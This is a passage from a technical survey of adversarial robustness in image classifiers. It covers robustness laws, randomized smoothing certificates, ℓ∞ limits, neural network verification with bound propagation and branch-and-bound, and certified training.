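That condition is quite restrictive, because a smooth fit takes about nd parameters and d is far above 61 for images. For larger Q, the proven bound weakens by a factor of order √(n/Q), so the size it requires for a smooth fit grows as n√d instead of nd. Peter found log-concave inputs for which this weakening really occurs, but only when Q is more than about 270 million times n. It is unknown whether the original rate holds between these limits.

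The bound for general log-concave inputs is also weaker by a factor of √log d, about 2.6 for MNIST. A proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, which concerns how strongly such distributions concentrate, removes this factor. Two teams announced proofs in October 2026.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) had already dropped the concentration assumption for inputs in a bounded region. It proved a bound of order √(n/p) for models with bounded parameters, and another of order n^(1/d) for models of any size. On MNIST, the first bound falls to 1 at only 60,000 parameters, and the second is 1.01. So the extra factor of d in the law comes from the concentration of the inputs, and it's unclear how much of that factor applies to photographs.

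### A version for classifiers

Rescaling a classifier's scores changes L but not the predictions. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces L with stability, the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite set of classifiers, it also replaces the parameter count with p, the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set. When d is large and p is at least n, a classifier whose training error is lower by γ than the best expected error in the set has stability at most of order √(p/nd)/γ.

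When a model has about as many parameters as training examples (p ≈ n), its stability is of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. This is about 0.036 for MNIST-sized inputs of length 1, which is similar to the distance from an input to the decision boundary in networks with random weights. High stability requires p ≈ nd. The theorem also covers classifiers whose outputs jump between values, such as networks with rounded weights.

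In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with network width. This is consistent with the theorem, but stability is an average, so many images can still lie close to the boundary.

### Errors on new inputs

The law relates L to the fit on training data. Bubeck and Sellke called its connection to errors under attack on new data a "fantastic" open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *Does Order Matter*. An attacker with radius ε can change the output by at most Lε, so the worst-case squared error on the training data is at most (√E + Lε)², where E is the error without an attack. On new data, the expected error is at least σ², with or without an attack. If the labels are coin tosses, the fit is perfect and Lε = 0.1, the worst-case error is at most 0.01 on the training data but at least 1 on new data.

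A smooth model that has fitted noise can thus look far more robust on its training data than it is on new data. But nearly all of this gap is ordinary overfitting, which also exists at ε = 0. More and colleagues' general bound on L is still of order n^(1/d), and it depends on the attack radius only for functions with small errors. This doesn't establish that a larger, smoother model makes fewer errors under attack on new images.

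Fitting noise can harm a model of any size. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that estimate a smooth function from noisy values. A model that fits these values closely has a noisy output at every training input, so an attacker can cause an error just by moving a new input onto a nearby training input. More training data puts more of these inputs within reach, which can make the model less robust. This problem affects every architecture unless the model stays far enough from the noisy values.

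In a simulation with one input dimension and 80 examples, an attack of size 0.05 raised the median squared error of an ordinary smoothing method from 0.072 to 0.158. For a version altered to pass within 0.3 of every training value, the error rose from 0.072 to 0.489.

The effect is much weaker in high dimensions, where training inputs are far apart. If 60,000 images were spread evenly over the 784-dimensional cube, an attacker would typically have to change some pixels by at least half of their range to reach any of them. Real images are closer together, but this mechanism is still unlikely to explain failures under perturbations of 8/255.

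### Why size is not enough

A lower bound on L rules out smooth fits by models that are too small, but it doesn't guarantee that large models are smooth. In a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues, random-feature models, whose first layer stays random, remain sensitive to perturbations at every size. Another type of model they analyzed does become robust at about nd parameters, so robustness depends on architecture as well as size.

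Shmalo trained two-layer networks to fit 192 random labels in 24 dimensions, with a penalty that favoured a small Lipschitz constant:

| Hidden units (m) | Measured L | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

A network with 16 times as many hidden units had an L only 14% lower, although the bound fell by three quarters. Training may have missed smoother solutions. It is unknown whether two-layer networks with far fewer hidden units than examples can achieve an L as low as √(n/m).

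A robust model does not have to be large if it does not fit the noise. The rule that separates Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres by distance from the centre has L = 1 and a single parameter, whatever n and d are. It makes no errors on correct labels, and if some training labels were wrong, it would still give the correct ones. Likewise, in Nakkiran's task with partly mislabelled black and white images, only the network that had fitted the wrong labels was not robust.

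## Averaging predictions over random noise

Averaging any function over random noise flattens its steepest parts, because two nearby inputs have almost the same noisy copies. A slowly changing classifier can therefore be built from a network that changes quickly. Randomized smoothing applies this to an existing model, the base classifier. It runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the class with the most votes. The resulting smoothed classifier has a certificate even if the base classifier's Lipschitz constant is unknown.

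Lécuyer and colleagues were the first to use the method to certify ImageNet classifiers, but their bound was loose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest bound possible from the votes alone.

### The certified radius

The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d input values. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, A, and let p_B be the probability for the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

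R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. It falls to 0.64 for p_A = 0.9 and to 0.13 for p_A = 0.6.

The formula doesn't contain d or anything about the base classifier's design. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of σ√d = 194, about 167 times the radius of 1.16.

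### The worst possible base classifier

If an attacker moves an image x by δ, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead of x. The vote shares at x do not determine the shares at x + δ, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes for the correct class. With p_A = 0.99, this classifier can be wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of x. Those errors lose the most votes when they fall on points that become much more common after the move. For Gaussian noise, the factor by which a point becomes more common depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ.

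The worst base classifier is therefore wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In the example, this boundary is 1.16 from x. Moving x by 0.5 along δ leaves about 91% of the noisy copies on the correct side, and moving it by 1 leaves about 63%. The share falls to one half at 1.16. For the same move, every other base classifier with the same p_A classifies at least as many noisy copies correctly.

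Since this worst case can occur, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone in the two-class case. The radius is exact for linear classifiers. For example, the plain grey image in the three-pixel example lies 0.02 from the decision boundary. With σ = 0.02, class A gets Φ(1) = 84% of the votes, and the formula gives 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. Smoothing doesn't make this classifier more robust, because its majority vote matches its ordinary prediction for every image. Smoothing helps when the base classifier misclassifies small regions near an image, because votes from outside those regions can outnumber votes from inside them.

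Levine et al. and Salman et al. showed in 2019 that the radius also follows from a Lipschitz bound. If p(x) is a class's vote share at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A perturbation of size r can therefore lower this value for A, and raise it for the runner-up, by at most r/σ each. A stays ahead if its original lead, Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), exceeds 2r/σ, which gives R. As in Lipschitz-bounded networks, the certificate is a margin divided by a limit on the rate of change, but here the limit comes from the noise instead of the weights.

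### Predicting and certifying with a finite number of votes

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so both prediction and certification rely on samples. To predict a class, the method of Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on, for example, 100 noisy copies and count the votes.
2. Test whether the leading class could be ahead of the runner-up by chance.
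3. Return the leading class if the chance of a wrong answer is at most α, and otherwise abstain.

With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two classes, the method predicts a class only if that class gets at least 67 votes, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each image and on 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by moving an image, within the certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied, because the certificate covers only the class that would win with unlimited votes.

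Certification needs a second, larger sample:

1. Use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class A.
2. Run the base classifier on 10,000 or 100,000 new copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to get the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If σ = 0.5 and 9,900 of 10,000 votes go to A, the lower bound on A's probability at 99.9% confidence is about 0.987. Using this bound instead of the observed frequency of 0.99 reduces the certified radius from 1.16 to about 1.11.

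The last step treats all other votes as if they went to one other class, which can discard useful information when there are many classes. If A has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the two-class formula certifies nothing, while the full formula certifies a radius of 0.58σ. But bounding every class separately widens the confidence bounds. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes confidence intervals that work well at both small and large radii.

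Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all n votes go to A, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), which gives these radii for α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Largest certifiable radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

This limit applies even when the base classifier gives the same answer for every input, which makes its true radius infinite. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 noisy copies.

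Sutton and colleagues argue that certifying robustness with random noise may take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, because random noise so rarely reveals adversarial examples. This is a good objection to using noise to test the base classifier's own robustness, but smoothing certifies the majority vote, which can be robust even if the base classifier has adversarial examples that are missing from the samples.

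### The chance of a false certificate

With α = 0.001, each image has at most a 0.1% chance of getting a radius that is too large. A system that certified a million images could therefore issue an average of up to 1,000 false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security depends on the guarantee, and say that a smaller α would require many more noisy copies.

Reducing the chance of error, α, takes less extra computation than this objection suggests. For a unanimous vote, going from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many copies for the same radius. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the largest radius falls from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. The thousands of runs needed at any reasonable α are a more serious problem.

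### Removing the noise before classification

A network trained on clean photographs usually performs badly on very noisy ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with the same amount of noise that they used for certification. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, but the classifier certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.

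Another solution is to remove the noise and then use an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model is trained to estimate a clean image from a mixture of √w parts image and √(1 − w) parts noise, for many values of w. To match a given σ, they chose the w for which (1 − w)/w = σ², multiplied the noisy image by √w and ran the diffusion model once. These models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, so σ must be doubled before w is calculated. For example, σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, which gives w = 0.5.

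Diffusion models normally remove noise in many steps, adding a little new noise each time. This gives sharper pictures, but the model may add details that belong to another class. A single step gives a blurrier picture that is usually truer to the original. Some samplers avoid adding new noise, and one of them raised an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 1 from 35.8% to 53.8%. But it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy, so certification takes far more computation.

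The results of Carlini and colleagues on ImageNet show how the choice of σ affects accuracy. The columns after clean accuracy give certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius:

| σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the number of votes limits the radius that can be certified. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.80. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise, so a classifier designed for large radii does worse at small ones.

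### Progress on ImageNet

Later work tried to reduce the errors that remain after denoising. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on denoised images that were especially hard to classify. To produce these images, they adjusted random noise by gradient ascent to raise the classifier's loss after denoising. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead trained a single network to represent an image similarly at different noise levels, which makes a separate denoiser unnecessary.

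The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii. Each result uses the best noise level for its radius, so a row can include results from several classifiers.

| Method | Runs per image | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 100,000 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
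| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | not reported |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The highest figures come from only 100 test images, so the 64% at radius 1 has a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. The comparison with ordinary training on denoised images is more informative. With the same classifier design, the harder training images raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at radius 0.5 and from 59% to 64% at radius 1.

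The method's results depend heavily on the strength of the ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues used one with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs and certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5. When Lei and colleagues repeated the method with a smaller classifier that had 81.4% accuracy, that figure fell to 61.0%. Their own network beat this smaller version at every radius, but it beat the original results only at the larger ones. Their network was also much faster, taking 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an image with 100,000 copies, while the diffusion model took 3 minutes 52 seconds with 10,000.

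Smoothing still certifies far more ImageNet photographs than Lipschitz-bounded networks do. At radius 1, the smoothed classifier of Carlini and colleagues certifies 54.3%, compared with 22.4% for the best LipNeXt model. The smoothed classifier had the advantage of training on additional data, and its certificates, unlike LipNeXt's, are subject to sampling error.

### Different noise for different images

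Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and others do not, so using a single σ for all of them is a compromise. Choosing σ separately for each image could help, but an attacker might then alter an image to change its σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the usual certificate remains valid if the chosen σ stays the same throughout the certified region.

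The choice of σ can also be smoothed. One smoothed model selects σ and certifies a radius within which the selection cannot change. A second model classifies the image with that σ and certifies its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The two models' chances of error add up, so each is limited to half of α, the total allowed chance of error.

This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 by a relative 20% over earlier ways of choosing the noise for each input. Sun and colleagues also report gains on ImageNet, including 17.1% at radius 1. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

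### Using fewer runs

Two methods from 2026 reduce the number of runs much further, but with weaker or less certain guarantees. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the full certificate with a quick check. An image might pass, for example, if the model gives its top class a high enough score on one noisy copy. They set the threshold using a separate sample of images, so that predictions an attacker has changed rarely pass.

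The check must also work on attacked images, although the sample contains only clean ones. The version of the method that needs less computation uses the smoothing formula to allow for this difference. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.14 and a permitted error rate of 5%, the threshold must keep the error rate on noisy copies of the clean sample below about 2.7%.

On ImageNet at this radius, ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image certified 70.1% of images, counting both correct and incorrect predictions. With 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the class, 56.1% passed the quick check. Running the full certificate on images that failed the check raised the share to 72.4%, but took an average of 829 runs per image.

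The 5% limit holds on average over images and possible calibration samples, not for each particular image. Errors could be concentrated in one class. The limit assumes that the original images come from the same distribution as the calibration sample, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses images on which the check fails.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of noise without running the network on noisy copies of the image. They approximate most of the network near the image with a linear function and use it to calculate how Gaussian noise would affect the class scores. They then approximate the resulting class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that a computer can sample very quickly. On small devices, this method was up to 494 times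 as fast as ordinary smoothing.

The confidence bound in Lin and colleagues' method is based on counts of samples from the Dirichlet distribution, so it covers the random error in those samples but not the error in the linear approximation, although they describe the result as a formal guarantee. The approximation is meant for small noise, whereas noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97 on an ImageNet photograph. A certificate for the real majority vote would also have to bound the approximation error.

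### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞ perturbations

An ℓ2 certificate also gives some protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing all d input values by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 size ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to R/√d. For ImageNet, with d = 150,528, a radius of 1 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ changes of only up to 0.66/255, less than one brightness step. The same radius covers changing a single value from black to white, or a hundred values by 25 steps each.

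The usual ℓ∞ radius for ImageNet, 4/255, corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius requires σ of at least 1.6. In Carlini and colleagues' results, clean accuracy had already fallen to 60% at σ = 1. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, they certified 65.5% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers ℓ∞ changes up to 2.3/255, well below the usual 8/255.

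Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might protect better against other perturbations. In 2020, Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues independently proved strong limits on such protection against ℓ∞ attacks. A base classifier that uses only the average of all d values illustrates the problem. If the noise in each value is independent and has standard deviation s, the noise in the average has standard deviation s/√d and is nearly Gaussian, whatever the shape of the original noise.

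A base classifier might threshold the average of its d input values, each with independent noise of standard deviation s. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the average by ε. If the correct class has 99% of the votes, a change of about 2.33s/√d is enough to reduce its share to one half. A certificate that uses only vote shares must allow for this classifier, so it can't guarantee a larger ℓ∞ radius. Gaussian noise already achieves this radius. Certifying a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet with the same vote share would require s to be about 2.6, more than twice the range from black to white.

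Kumar and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for a broad class of independent noise distributions. Blum and colleagues also allowed dependence between pixels, and showed that the noise in almost every pixel still needs a standard deviation that grows as √d. Other noise distributions can therefore improve the result by at most a constant factor, unless the certificate uses more information than the vote shares.

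Enlarging an image by copying pixels does not necessarily make the problem worse, because a classifier can average the noisy copies of each pixel. It then tolerates more noise, so the certified ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d.

### Using more information about the base classifier

The limits assume the worst base classifier consistent with the votes, so measurements that rule out that classifier can help. In 2020, Mohapatra and colleagues proposed estimating both the vote share and how fast it changes near the image. With a flat boundary, the share changes as fast as the noise allows. If the measured change is slower, the real base classifier cannot have such a boundary, and a larger radius is possible. Estimating the rate takes additional noisy runs.

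In 2022, Li and colleagues instead counted votes under a second noise distribution. They proved that the certified ℓ2 radius can then grow as √d, which would keep the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking. This requires the base classifier to be correct on nearly all noisy copies within a large region around the image. Real classifiers only partly meet this condition, and the measured gains were much smaller than one might expect from the theorem.

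Another source of information is a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change as its input changes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines layers with bounded Lipschitz constants and random noise inside the network. It reports certified accuracy on ImageNet of 55.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 40.7% at a radius of 1, both with σ = 0.25.

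The second figure is hard to explain by votes, because even 100,000 unanimous votes with σ = 0.25 certify a radius of only 0.95. Dhar and colleagues also derive a certificate from the margin between average scores, and this limit does not apply to it. That certificate requires the whole network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. They bound the constant of each block of layers by 2, but ten such blocks in a row can have a constant as high as 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the block bound alone does not justify the certificate.

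## Proving robustness by tracking bounds through the network

Verification checks whether any perturbation within ε can change an unmodified network's predicted class for a given image. By contrast, randomized smoothing certifies a majority vote, and Lipschitz bounds work well only for networks designed around them. For each incorrect class, a verifier searches for the smallest margin by which the true class's score exceeds that class's score anywhere within ε. If all these margins are positive, no attack within ε can succeed.

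Brau and colleagues distinguish complete from incomplete verifiers. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on the lead. A positive bound proves robustness. If the bound is negative, the verifier returns "unknown", because the network may be robust even though the bound is too low to prove it.

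### Intervals and triangles

The simplest incomplete method is interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for every value, layer by layer. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) give the arithmetic in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. If every input to a linear unit can change by up to ε, the unit's output can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. At a ReLU, the method applies the function to both limits. The limits are exact for a linear classifier, so the method finds the three-pixel classifier's true ℓ∞ distance of 0.012.

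Interval bounds can be too loose when a network combines two values that depend on the same input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so it lies in [0, 1]. Interval bounds put each ReLU in [0, 1] and the sum in [0, 2], but the sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

Such errors grow with depth. A layer that rotates two values by 45 degrees preserves every length, but the interval bounds become √2 times as wide. Ten such layers together map the original square of possible values onto itself, yet the bounds end up 32 times too wide.

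The triangle relaxation tracks how each ReLU's output y depends on its input z. If z lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows every point in the triangle given by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ (z + 1)/2. In the example, the upper limits on the two ReLUs are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. These sum to 1 for every x, and the lower limits sum to 0, so the result is the exact range [0, 1].

Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within ε, need a triangle. All others either return their input or return zero throughout the region, so they cause no error.

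### Linear bounds

Linear programming can find the tightest bound that all of a network's triangles allow, but it takes too long for large networks. Linear bound propagation, which the CROWN family of verifiers uses, keeps only two lines per unstable ReLU, one above the function and one below. If the input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l) and the lower line is αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

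The verifier starts with the correct class's lead over a rival class at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with its lower bounding line where the coefficient is positive and its upper bounding line where the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true lead, and computing its minimum within ε requires one sum of absolute weights. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly.

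The lower limit depends on the slopes α. In the example with |x|, using α = 1 for one ReLU and α = 0 for the other gives a lower limit of x or −x, which can fall to −1. Equal slopes give the correct limit of 0. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the limit. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so a poor choice can make the proof fail but can't lead to a false proof.

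### Splitting the problem

Even the full triangle relaxation is sometimes too loose. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of finding the larger of two numbers, which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output, but the triangle relaxation's upper bound, x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

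Splitting the inputs into two cases removes the error. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU returns its input and the output is x₁. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the ReLU returns zero and the output is x₂. Neither can exceed 1. Branch-and-bound does this systematically:

1. Attack the image, and stop if the attack finds an adversarial example.
2. Compute a lower limit on the lead. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the region into a part where its input is at least zero and a part where it is at most zero.
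4. Compute a new limit for each part and discard the parts where it is positive.
5. Keep splitting until no part remains, an adversarial example turns up or the time runs out.

Branch-and-bound is complete because once every unstable ReLU has been split, the network is linear in each part and linear programming gives the exact answer. But 30 unstable ReLUs can produce about a billion parts, so the method is practical only if it can discard most of them early. That depends on tight bounds and on splitting the right ReLUs first.

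### Why no verifier is fast on every network

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. The proof turns 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. Other units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input sets all these units to zero, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

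The NP-completeness theorem concerns the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them. Puzzles of that size are often easy for modern solvers, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that we can't tell much from NP-completeness alone about which networks are too hard to verify.

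### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers entered the competition, most running on a single graphics chip. The main track had 3,373 questions, with time limits from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes each. Many concerned image classifiers, and others aircraft controllers, power grids or databases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

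| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixels) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
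| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | about 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on the aircraft networks. When researchers first verified these networks, a single question took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions, and the winner often needed about two seconds.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every question about VGG-16, though some of those questions allow changes to only a single pixel. More than a third of the questions it left open concerned two tiny vision transformers at ε = 1/255. Transformers contain products and exponentials that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excludes the images that simple linear bounds could already certify.

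Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result is hard to assess because ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 questions. The benchmark's designers had also discarded images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose errors in verifiers.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, gives an idea of what branch-and-bound contributes. It runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than the winner, but only 544 proofs. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner.

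### How tight bounds can get without splitting

Tighter bounds would reduce the amount of splitting needed. In 2019, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the tightest bounds possible when each ReLU is relaxed separately. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, these bounds closed little of the gap between the robustness that faster relaxations could certify and the robustness measured with PGD attacks. The looseness came from relaxing each ReLU separately, so better algorithms that did the same could not remove it.

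Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and whose interval bounds are nearly exact. The network may have to be impractically large, however, and nearly exact bounds are not always enough to prove a property. In 2021 the same researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true property of the network at those points that interval bounds cannot prove.

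As Mao and colleagues report, Baader and colleagues showed in 2024 that the triangle relaxation can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Rewriting x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) as a different ReLU network therefore doesn't help.

Bounds that treat several values jointly can overcome this limit. When both inputs are between 0 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never more than 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact upper bound of 1 for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, without splitting. Mao and colleagues proved that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some ReLU network for which joint bounds of this kind are exact.

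They also proved that joint bounds still fail on other networks, even if they cover a whole layer. In their example, the first layers map a square of inputs to a triangle with two spikes, whose tips are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). A convex region that contains both tips must also contain their midpoint (1, 1), which no input reaches. The remaining layers map each point (u₁, u₂) to |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. This is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 at every reachable point, so the best layer-by-layer lower bound is 0 instead of 1. Larger output weights can make this error arbitrarily large. Bounds that span several layers fail in the same way on some networks, unless they span the whole network.

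Some splitting is therefore unavoidable in general, but joint bounds can reduce it. Mao and colleagues proved that in the worst case, branch-and-bound with the best layer-wide bounds never needs more parts than with single-ReLU bounds, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Each layer-wide bound takes far more computation, though, so a proof with fewer parts may not be faster. As a compromise, α,β-CROWN adds a limited number of joint constraints, called cutting planes, to its linear bounds.

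### Training networks that are easy to verify

Even the best verifiers can prove little about ordinary adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 that kept 72.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test images, and it didn't certify any of them.

Certified training uses robustness bounds to compute the training loss. In its basic form, it computes interval bounds for each training image, finds the smallest margin they allow between the true class's score and each other class's score, and calculates the loss from those margins. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on it. Training usually starts with a tiny ε and raises it gradually, because the full radius makes early training unstable.

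Training with linear relaxations has consistently given worse results than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise. For example, the bounds can jump under CROWN's usual rule, which sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 0.99, the lower line is 0. If a small weight update moves the upper end to 1.01, the lower line becomes z, and the lower limit drops from 0 to −1. The gradient before the update does not reflect this jump. Interval limits change smoothly with the weights, apart from a few kinks.

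Later work supports this explanation. Balauca and colleagues reported in 2025 that smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise makes training with tight relaxations work much better. Loose bounds also do so well for a simpler reason, which is that training changes the network to make the bounds tighter. Interval bounds are fairly tight on networks trained with them, but far too loose to be useful on ordinary networks.

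The price is clean accuracy, because a network with narrow intervals everywhere can't respond strongly to detail. Most recent methods therefore combine interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP uses the loss

(1 − α) · (loss under a PGD attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds)

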